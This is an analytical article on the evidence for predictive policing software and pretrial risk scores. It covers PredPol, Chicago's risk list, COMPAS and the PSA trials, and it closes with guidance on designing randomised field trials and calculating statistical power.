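The Markup wrote that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". That is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault. Accounting for unreported crime doesn't change the comparison much. The Markup cites a national reporting rate of 41 percent for violent crime. If that rate applied to robberies and assaults, the software's true hit rate for them would be about 1.4 percent, but the rate for random boxes would rise in the same proportion.

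A forecast can do better than randomly chosen boxes and still not be useful to a patrol officer. Only one in 179 robbery and assault predictions was correct. Officers' recorded visits averaged about 20 minutes, so an officer visiting at random times during the shift would be present for a matching crime about once in 6,000 visits. Patrols can also deter crime after they leave, but there was no crime to deter in most boxes.

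### Would a map of past crime have done as well?

The published totals don't show how well a map of past crimes would have predicted later ones, because that depends on where crimes happened as well as how many there were. The Markup did not test this, but it has released the crime reports and predictions, so a researcher could build a map from the spring's crimes and score it on the autumn's. A map based on a full year of earlier crime would require older records, since the reports The Markup obtained begin in late February 2018.

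The software's advantage over random boxes is about what police might get from knowing their worst blocks. In a Seattle study cited by The Markup, half of the reported crime happened on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks, so those blocks had about 11 times the average amount. If a simple map of Plainfield had found places with the same concentration of robbery and assault, about 0.5 percent of its boxes would have been correct, compared with 0.6 percent for the software. This comparison is rough, because the Seattle researchers identified the blocks from the same crimes they were counting, which is easier than predicting, and Plainfield may be different.

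The software also often predicted crime in the same places. The Markup's data sheet *Plainfield, N.J.* shows that the most heavily marked 500-foot squares each received between 1,040 and 1,240 predictions in 312 days. The top of that range is about four a day, or one for every shift. A place marked on every shift may be dangerous, but the predictions don't help officers decide when to go there. Elgin's police chief wrote that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

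### Whose neighbourhoods did PredPol mark?

The Plainfield predictions came from a much larger leak. The Markup (2021), working with the technology site Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police and sheriff's departments that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the areas with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. The areas were census block groups, which are much bigger than PredPol's boxes, but The Markup found a similar pattern when it checked individual blocks in places with stable populations.

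PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no demographic data and that those neighbourhoods received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. That could explain the pattern, but it doesn't make it harmless, because reported crime depends on who calls the police and where officers are looking. The Markup found that places with many predictions already tended to have high arrest rates. PredPol's founders had found a way to spread predictions more evenly between racial groups, with some loss of accuracy, but the company did not adopt it.

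The Markup could not measure how accurate the leaked predictions were, because it did not have the matching crime reports and patrol logs for most cities. At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software predicted assaults 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The software seems to have predicted far too many assaults, but a hit rate can't be calculated from arrests because many assaults don't lead to one. PredPol said that the department had set up too many shifts, which produced repeated predictions.

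### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List had a similar problem with rare events. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). The Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model, which used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It counted how many people arrested with that person had later become homicide victims, and did the same for people arrested with any of that person's co-arrestees. Police reviewed the scores, used their own intelligence to adjust the selection, and put 426 people on the list.

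Over the next year Chicago had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were on the list. Those three were 0.7 percent of the victims and, by coincidence, 0.7 percent of the people listed. Listed people were killed at nearly 50 times the citywide rate, so the list identified people at unusually high risk. The study's figure of 233 times is higher because it compares listed people with residents who had no criminal record.

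Even so, a programme limited to these 426 people could have prevented at most a tiny share of the city's homicides. Another 64 victims were among roughly 17,750 unlisted people with at least one link to an earlier homicide victim. Adding all 17,750 to the list would have raised the share of victims covered to about 17 percent, but more than 99 percent of the people listed would not have been killed that year.

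### Did being on the list change anything?

To estimate the list's effect, Saunders and colleagues compared people on it with similar people who were not. Such people existed because districts differed in how many high-scoring residents they had, and because police left some high scorers off. The researchers estimated each person's probability of being listed from age, sex, race, arrests, contacts with police and links to homicide victims. They then gave more weight to unlisted people who closely resembled those on the list. For example, an unlisted person with a 75 percent probability counted as three people, and one with a 10 percent probability counted as about a ninth of a person. After this weighting, the listed people still had a higher average risk score, 269 against 209, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

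The intervals below are approximate and follow from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Odds for listed people, relative to the comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

The study found no sign that the list protected people, but it was too small to rule out that the odds of being shot fell by more than half or rose by three-quarters.

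The increase in arrests for shootings was statistically significant but based on few cases: nine listed people were arrested, against five in the weighted comparison group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. That would explain why listed people were arrested more often but not shot less often, and would mean that officers used a list of potential victims to look for suspects. The increase could also be due to remaining differences between the groups, or to chance, since the researchers tested several outcomes.

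Homicides across the city began to fall before the list existed, which could have made the pilot look successful. When the researchers modelled a change in April 2013, just after police received the list, they found a fall of 3.9 homicides a month. They then repeated the calculation with false start dates, and every month from October 2012 to March 2013 gave a larger fall, between 4.1 and 6.3 homicides a month.

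The list may have failed partly because nobody had decided what officers should do with it. Headquarters told district commanders to use the city's existing anti-gang programmes where possible and otherwise left the response to them. Seven of the 22 districts sent officers to find the people on the list, ten told officers to make contact if they noticed them, and five did some of both. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for crime in their districts, and the list did not come up in about two-thirds of them. Listed people had more recorded contact with police, but only one district had a formal programme of visits and letters warning them of their risk and offering services. The evaluation therefore tested the list with very little prevention work, and a well-run programme might have done better.

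### Later versions of the Chicago list

When RAND published its evaluation of the first version of the model, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. In the pilot, 6.8 percent of listed people were victims of a shooting or arrested for one within a year. The model's developers had reported that, for a later version, 29 percent of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence over 18 months. The two figures cover different periods and may count different kinds of involvement, so we can't tell from them how much the model had improved.

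The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five of the models. It did not calculate how often the scores were right, but it called them unreliable, meaning that they were not an adequate basis for police work. One reason was that police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything that happened in that period. The records also contained errors, including criminal activity dated after a person's death.

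By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the model covered everyone arrested in a four-year period, including those arrested for minor offences and those later acquitted. Someone who had survived a shooting but never been arrested had no score, although the model was supposed to identify future victims.

Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. About 16 percent of people with a score in version five were confirmed gang members, but one commander thought about 95 percent were, and another officer thought all of them were. The only training material for commanders described version three. All officers could see the scores, and from 2015 some arrest reports included them. Police ended the programme in November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants.

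### Could Los Angeles tell whether its programmes worked?

Los Angeles had much better records of where its patrols went. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined PredPol and Operation LASER, a programme that combined patrol zones with lists of "chronic offenders". Targeted crime had generally fallen as police presence rose, but the results varied by district and quarter. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions because the data could not separate the programmes' effects from other influences on crime.

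The patrol records were also less informative than they looked, because automatic and manual logs disagreed and much of the recorded time came from cars that were out of service or just driving through. Officers spent less than a minute at most of the PredPol locations. During the city's randomised trial, they had spent nine to ten hours a day in each division's boxes, so even a favourable trial result might not have applied to how police later used the software.

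Operation LASER varied widely between districts. The police were supposed to identify chronic offenders with a points system based on gang membership, violent arrests and similar factors. Of the eight districts the inspector general visited, two did not use the points, and five accepted informal suggestions from officers. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the programme was meant to reduce gun violence. Four sent letters to the people they listed, and two did not follow up at all.

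In the one encouraging evaluation, Justice & Security Strategies, the police department's research partner, reported that homicides in the Newton district fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, after the programme began there. It also found a significant fall in violent crime in Newton but not in 18 other districts. That comparison is better evidence than the drop in homicides alone, but the evaluation was not independent, because the firm had helped design the programme and received about $413,000 for its work. The police then extended LASER to 16 of the city's 21 districts, and the inspector general knew of no later study in any of them.

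## Did risk scores predict well, and did they change what judges did?

Risk scores ranked defendants better than chance, but only moderately well, and a two-variable formula predicted about as well as the best-known commercial tool. Showing judges a score made their decisions slightly more likely to match its recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where cases were randomly assigned to include a score or not, providing scores had no detectable effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail. Mecklenburg County relied less on money bail after adopting the PSA, but mostly because of decisions by magistrates who had not seen a score.

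### Three accuracy figures for COMPAS

COMPAS rates each defendant's risk of a new offence on a ten-point scale. Its developers reported AUCs of about 0.7 in a 2009 study, meaning that if you paired a defendant who reoffended with one who did not, the reoffender would have the higher score about 70% of the time.

The news organisation ProPublica then compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that the tool's predictions of reoffending were right 61 percent of the time and its predictions of violent reoffending 20 percent of the time. Both figures are precision, meaning that 61 percent of the people COMPAS marked as medium or high risk reoffended. The tool classified about 65 percent of all defendants correctly. The figures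 of 0.7, 65 percent and 61 percent are compatible because they measure different things, and a seller or a critic could call any of them the tool's accuracy.

ProPublica overstated precision because it mistakenly left out people with less than two years of records unless they had reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. If those rates are held constant, correcting the error lowers precision from 61 to about 52 percent.

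Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of Broward defendants and asked who would reoffend. On average they were right 62 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. A model that used only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67 percent of the time.

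The comparison with lay people is weaker than it looks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, point out that the participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. People did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. Judges rarely get that feedback, and they also have to pick out the relevant facts from police reports and arguments in court.

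The result for the two-variable model is harder to dismiss. Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those are questions about a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair but doesn't affect the comparison, which used the scores COMPAS actually gave. The company also objected that the study had no independent sample, which matters more because Dressel and Farid fitted and tested their model on people from one county, while Northpointe had built COMPAS for use in many places. Even so, a buyer would want to know why COMPAS, with its long questionnaire, predicted no better than a model using two facts already in the court file.

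### Equal calibration with unequal errors

ProPublica's main charge was racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had marked 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge, arguing that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Among defendants marked as medium or high risk in ProPublica's data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

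Both sets of figures can be right. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, and that 60 percent of people with a high score and 20 percent of people with a low score reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The tool is then equally calibrated for both groups. But if more people in group A have high scores, the error rates will differ (all numbers are invented):

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
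|---|---|---|
| High score | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Low score | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Base rate of reoffending | 44% | 28% |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score (false positive rate) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score (false negative rate) | 8 of 44 (18%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The following formula connects these rates:

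false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

For group A this gives (0.44 ÷ 0.56) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (36 ÷ 44) = 0.43, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. A developer can equalise the error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but then "high risk" means something different for each. The conflict is avoided only if the tool never makes mistakes or the groups have equal base rates.

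Despite this arithmetic, COMPAS may still be biased. The base rates come from records of arrests and charges, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can be perfectly calibrated to the records and still overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Missed hearings are a better test in this respect because they depend less on where police patrol.

### How well do other tools predict?

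Most other tools perform about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. A review of nine sentencing tools found a range of 0.42 to 0.82, which narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. A vendor with several small studies to choose from could therefore easily quote a flattering result.

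According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk assessment tools in use are simple weighted sums, and studies disagree about whether machine learning predicts better. They suggest that a few facts about age and criminal history may not contain many complicated patterns for a model to find.

A 2013 meta-analysis by Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel found that tools for predicting violence performed better in studies by their own designers than in studies by other researchers. The odds ratio, a measure of predictive performance, was about 6 in the designers' studies and 3 in the others. If a tool is equally good at recognising people who will and won't be violent, those ratios correspond to being right about 71 and 63 percent of the time. That gap is smaller than the doubled odds ratio suggests, but as large as many of the differences that sellers advertise. It could come from biased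 analysis or selective publication. Designers may also train their assessors better than an ordinary court would, in which case their results could be honestly reported and still too high for a buyer to expect.

### How the Dane County trial worked

An AUC doesn't measure whether judges decide better with a score than without one. The PSA's developers hoped for a large improvement, because their research had found that courts often released high-risk defendants and detained low-risk ones. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) describes how Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab set up a randomised trial in Dane County to test whether the PSA improved judges' decisions.

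Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. The PSA's scores feed into a local set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which recommends one or the other. The commissioner can ignore the recommendation.

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff printed a report with the scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation for even-numbered cases, and the software suppressed the report for odd-numbered ones. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) write in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that prosecutors couldn't steer cases into one group because only the clerk knew which number came next. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever the lawyers said at the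 hearing, so the trial tested what the report added to ordinary practice.

The lab randomised cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and planned to follow each for two years. One commissioner heard the vast majority of them, which made the two groups more comparable but also made the results depend heavily on one person's habits. The commissioner could also have learned from the printed reports how the PSA scores people and applied that knowledge to cases without a report. That would make the score's effect look smaller than it was.

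### Interim and final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months of the trial, with one year of follow-up. The lab estimated that this was about a fifth of the information the trial would eventually produce. The commissioner had become slightly more lenient with people the PSA-DMF report rated low risk and slightly stricter with those it rated high risk. Bail also varied less from case to case. The lab found no significant difference in days in jail, missed hearings, new arrests or measures of racial fairness, and warned that it was too early for conclusions.

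Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest in the same period. The percentages and approximate intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| Result | No score (943 cases) | Score (948 cases) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to +3.5) |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to +4.6) |
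| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to +3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to +3.2) |

These figures could not rule out a fall of four points in new crime, which would have been a worthwhile reduction. There was also some evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but the researchers called it only suggestive.

The final results came in January 2024 and were much the same. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found a clear but modest change in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the report, compared with 58 percent without it. Most of the difference came from commissioners setting bail of $500 or less instead.

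While their cases were pending, 28 percent of people in the group with reports committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, which was not a significant difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. If the full trial held five times as much information as the interim data, the interval for new crime would be less than half as wide, which would make a reduction of more than two or three percentage points unlikely.

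### Why did nothing change?

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court did not miss it much more often than people with low scores. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the commissioner's conditions kept some high-risk people from missing court, the score would look less accurate than it was.

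The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. The lab estimated, for example, that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

In the first-arrest data, the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the report and 76 percent with it. Suppose the report therefore changed the decision in 6 percent of cases, and 5 percent of those people behaved differently as a result. It would then have changed the behavior of about 3 people in 1,000, even if every changed decision was for the better. No trial of this size could detect an effect that small. Even a perfect score would have achieved little if the commissioner rarely changed a decision because of it. The true number of changed decisions could be higher, since some changes toward the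 recommendation may have been cancelled out by changes away from it.

The commissioner's decisions agreed with the PSA 70 percent of the time when the commissioner had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it. Most of the apparent compliance with the tool would have happened without it, because a commissioner who had read the file usually reached the same decision.

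### Did the score improve the decisions themselves?

Judging decisions is harder than counting outcomes, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Members of the same team found a way around this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who goes on to commit a crime, and cash bail for someone who would not have committed one without it.

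The second error is invisible in any single case. But because chance formed the two groups, each should have about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of them get a signature bond in one group, fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail. The counts from the first-arrest data illustrate the calculation:

1. Without the score, 22.4 percent of people got a signature bond and committed a new crime. With it, 21.3 percent did. The first kind of error fell by about 1.1 points.
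2. Without the score, 52.4 percent got a signature bond and committed no new crime. With it, 53.1 percent did. The second kind of error therefore fell by about 0.7 points.
3. Together, errors fell by about 1.7 points before rounding, but the 95 percent interval runs from 9 points fewer to 5.5 points more.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between the groups, and also found no significant improvement. The rough interval still includes a useful improvement, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit, though any benefit was probably modest.

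They then asked what would have happened if the recommendation had replaced the commissioner's decision. The recommendation called for cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in 25 percent without the report. Following the recommendation every time would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail. The paper concludes that the PSA alone is less accurate than the commissioner, but for new crime its overall error rate was significantly higher only among non-white defendants. Across all defendants, the commissioner was clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), reports that the recommendation made significantly more errors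 overall than the commissioner for violent crime.

The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It too was harsher than the commissioner and would have imposed more unnecessary bail. The test used one prompt and a model that is now old, so it doesn't show how a current system would do.

### A second trial in Utah

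Members of the team have since run a larger trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 first-arrest cases. Judges made the first bail decision from a computer file, without a hearing, and a random selection of the files included the PSA. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, paid for part of this research and part of the Dane County analysis. The results did not flatter the PSA, so the sponsor's influence is less of a worry than it would otherwise be.

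Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges released 18.3 percent of people this way when they did not see the PSA and 23.6 percent when they did. That is a rise of 5.3 points, with a rough interval of 3.7 to 6.9, so the PSA clearly made some difference. But when judges saw a PSA that recommended release, they still imposed cash bail about 72 percent of the time.

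In a rough comparison based on the published shares, about 16.2 percent of people in the group without the PSA and 17.1 percent in the group with it had a new arrest or citation within two years. The 0.8-point difference could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a decrease of 0.6 points to an increase of 2.3. Utah therefore released more people with no clear rise in crime, though a small rise remains possible.

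In Utah, the PSA's recommendations had some predictive value. Among people whose judges did not see the recommendations, about 13 percent of those with a recommendation for release were rearrested or cited over two years, compared with 22 percent of the rest. This gap could overstate or understate the PSA's predictive power, because some people spent part of that time in jail, where they could not offend.

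The two trials suggest that a score's effect on release depends on how strict judges already are. In Dane County, the recommendations were harsher than the commissioner's decisions, and the share of signature bonds stayed the same. In Utah, they were more lenient than the judges' decisions, and release increased. A county can't use a tool's AUC to predict which result it will get.

### How overrides can cancel a better prediction

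Suppose a judge decides 100 cases and gets 65 right, while a tool would get 70 right (again, invented numbers). They agree on 75 cases, of which 55 are right. In the other 25, the tool is right 15 times and the judge 10 times. The benefit of showing the judge the tool's advice depends on what happens in those 25 cases:

| Advice the judge accepts when they disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
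| None of it | 65 |
| All of it | 70 |
| 5 times when the tool is right and 5 times when it is wrong | 65 |
| Only the 15 times when the tool is right | 80 |

In the third row, the judge changes ten decisions and gains nothing. The fourth row is the outcome advocates want when they say a tool should support judges, not replace them. That outcome requires judges to recognise which advice is wrong.

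Simulations often assume that courts will always follow a tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a prominent simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which following a machine-learning model's advice could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without increasing detention, or detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Kleinberg's team found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and to treat low-risk people charged with serious offences as dangerous. A tool could correct this only if judges accepted its advice in those cases.

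A study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, also described in the review, looked at overrides by 62 judges. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose case had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. The judges were using information the algorithm lacked, but only some of it was useful.

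Dane County's commissioner showed no clear skill at choosing when to override the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best simple rule for when the commissioner should see the PSA report would limit it to people with fairly high scores and a violence flag. That rule would have reduced errors by only one case in 100.

An override isn't always a mistake, though. The law may require a judge to consider punishment, fairness or a defendant's family as well as risk. If a judge spares a 19-year-old from prison despite a high score, the prediction may be correct and the decision still defensible. But if judges override scores this way, a buyer shouldn't expect the reduction in crime that the predictions seemed to make possible.

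### Kentucky and Virginia

Two statewide studies suggest that judges' response to risk scores can also fade. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used records of more than a million cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and over the following years judges gradually returned toward their old habits. Missed hearings and crime by people awaiting trial both rose.

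Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to help divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but that neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. Judges often departed from the score's advice, and its influence declined with time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted greater leniency than the score advised, while Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

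Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Imprisonment would have fallen and reoffending would have risen slightly, which is roughly the trade-off Virginia's legislature wanted. They assumed that people in prison, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had in fact imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, the rise in reoffending would have been larger than they estimated.

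Neither state chose at random where or when to use its score, so other changes could have influenced the results. But the results fit those of the two trials, in which judges moved toward the advice without fully adopting it. They also make it less likely that Dane County's result was due only to one commissioner's stubbornness.

### The case for scores as part of reform

Defenders of these tools point out that reducing crime was never the only goal. They consider it a success if a county releases more people with no increase in crime or missed hearings, because this keeps those people from losing jobs and homes and saves public money.

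Mecklenburg County is their best example. Redcross and colleagues estimated the effects for people arrested in December 2014, six months after the county adopted the PSA and other reforms:

| Result | Projected from earlier trend | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Money bail | 51.1% | 40.4% |
| Release without money or supervision | 36.9% | 46.6% |
| Jailed for at least one day | 72.8% | 62.9% |
| Found guilty | 33.2% | 29.4% |
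| Missed a hearing | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| New charge while the case was pending | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| New charge within a year of arrest | 39.8% | 41.9% |

The drop in jailing would matter a great deal to the people spared, though most of them would have stayed only a day or two. The share of people held for more than ten days hardly changed. The fall in guilty findings may also be a benefit, because people in jail sometimes plead guilty just to get out.

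The claim that crime did not rise is less well supported. The evaluators found no detectable effect on new charges while cases were pending, but the length of that period depends on how fast courts work. Over a fixed year, the rate of new charges was 2.1 percentage points above the projection, mostly because of new felony charges. If both estimates were exact, the county would have spared about 100 of every 1,000 people an initial stay in jail, and about 21 more per 1,000 would have faced a new charge. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but the projections are uncertain enough that the true rise could be zero or considerably larger than estimated.

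It is even less clear that the score caused the change. Magistrates, who never saw it, released 29.8 percent of people without requiring money or supervision, against a projected 18 percent. To isolate the judges' response, the evaluators looked at domestic violence cases, which magistrates can't decide. Judges who had the report released 39.3 percent of these defendants without requiring money or supervision, against a projected 35.6 percent, a difference the evaluators did not consider significant. These cases are unusual. The county had also used a different risk score since 2011, so the comparison shows the effect of switching tools rather than adopting one for the first time.

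Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk assessment tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration and 15 percent lower odds of reoffending. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. In Kentucky, release rose slightly, but crime also rose. Utah is the strongest evidence for defenders of the tools, because the PSA was assigned at random and release clearly rose, but the increase was half the size of Mecklenburg's.

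A score might also help indirectly, by giving officials a reason voters will accept for relaxing bail. Mecklenburg's magistrates may have been more willing to release people because the county had adopted a tool meant to identify the dangerous ones. No study has tested this, and a trial like Dane County's can't, because both groups are under the same policy. A county could test it by introducing the new bail rules with a score in some courts and without one in others.

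## What must a field trial have to settle a vendor's claim?

A big city could test within a year or two whether a system cuts shooting deaths by a quarter, as long as it randomly selects which areas get the system and the vendor can't choose the analysis afterwards. No realistic trial could show whether gunshot sensors save enough lives to cover their cost. By the usual cost-benefit calculation, Chicago's sensors would have done so by preventing less than one death a year, an effect too small to detect in crime figures.

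### Design rules from earlier failures

A trial should start with a written plan that states the claim, the main outcome, the comparator, the length of the trial and the result that would count against the system. Otherwise someone can later pick the analysis that most favours the system. PredPol's 7.4 percent reduction in Los Angeles, for example, did not come from the randomised comparison, and Shreveport's police could have announced a success if they had stopped after four months instead of seven.

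A plan also protects vendors. The UChicago Justice Project reported that responses to other emergencies got faster after Chicago shut down SoundThinking's gunshot detection system. The company objected that the study ignored the system's "core purpose" of detecting unreported gunfire and getting help there sooner. If the city and the company had agreed in writing on what the system was for, they could have argued about the result rather than its purpose.

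A trial should compare the product with the best cheap alternative. For a crime forecast, that is a map of the past year's crime, and for a risk score, it is a formula using age and previous convictions. A product that beats only randomly placed boxes is not worth its price.

Evaluators also have to keep treated and untreated cases apart. In Dane County, the same commissioner handled both groups and could have applied lessons from the risk reports to cases without one. Randomising whole courts would prevent that but leave far fewer units to compare. In Philadelphia's forecasting trial, Ratcliffe and colleagues randomised whole police districts and used passwords to lock the comparison districts out of the software. That was wise because the patrol cars kept leaving their 500-foot boxes and would have driven through any untreated boxes nearby. Trials of gunshot sensors need a similar buffer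 because the sensors can pick up shots from across a boundary. Engineers should also check every site before random assignment. In Philadelphia's sensor trial they checked afterwards, and only eight of 17 pairs kept their random assignments.

Someone must record whether staff used the system. Plainfield paid for forecasts that its officers ignored, so nobody can tell from its crime figures what effect following the forecasts would have had. Philadelphia's police cars had no automatic location records, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts and noted the crew's main activity every 15 minutes. The main analysis should still compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, including shifts when a car broke down or the crew was busy with an arrest. Comparing only the shifts when officers complied would over-represent quiet shifts, the same problem as in Los Angeles.

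The plan must also say how to count cases that nobody can resolve. New York's records are consistent with any precision from 13 to 95 percent, depending on how one counts the unconfirmed alerts. An evaluator should publish both limits and then try to narrow the range. One way is to set off blanks and fireworks at secret times and places, without telling the company's reviewers. The fireworks would show how often false alerts get past the reviewers.

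### Who should hold the data?

A seller can influence a result without falsifying anything. Tools for predicting violence had about twice the odds ratio in studies by their designers as in studies by other researchers. The buyer or a public funder should therefore choose and pay the evaluator, and the study's authors should declare any stake in the product, as Ratcliffe and colleagues did.

The evaluator also needs a full copy of the raw data from the start, including alerts, recordings, times and software versions. Ratcliffe's team wanted to report which variables had driven HunchLab's forecasts, but by the time they wrote their paper, Azavea had sold the software to ShotSpotter and the log files were no longer available. The seller should leave the product unchanged during the trial or log every change. Otherwise the results may apply only to a version that nobody uses, as happened with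 Chicago's list of likely victims.

The contract should let the evaluator publish whatever the trial finds. The seller can correct errors and attach a reply, but should not be able to delay or veto publication. The police should not have a veto either, since a department that has bought a system also has reasons to want good results. The right to publish may matter more than who pays for the trial. The foundation behind the PSA helped fund research that found little benefit from it, while the audits ShotSpotter commissioned never tested whether its alerts were gunfire.

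### How many shootings does a trial need?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Evaluators usually aim for 80 percent. With crime counts, power depends on the number of crimes, and splitting the data into more days or map squares doesn't increase it. In *Poisson designs and minimum detectable effects*, Wheeler (2024) analysed the same simulated crimes as 20 separate periods and then as two totals, and got the same estimate and margin of error both times.

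Suppose the area without sensors expects n shootings during the trial and the area with sensors expects r × n, so that r is 0.9 if sensors cut shootings by 10 percent. If shootings are independent events, their counts follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is then:

√(1/n + 1/(rn))

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives:

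n = 2.8² × (1 + 1/r) ÷ (ln r)²

For a 10 percent fall, this is 7.84 × 2.11 ÷ 0.0111, or about 1,500 shootings.

| True fall in shootings | Shootings each area must expect if sensors do nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 25% | 220 |
| 20% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,100 |
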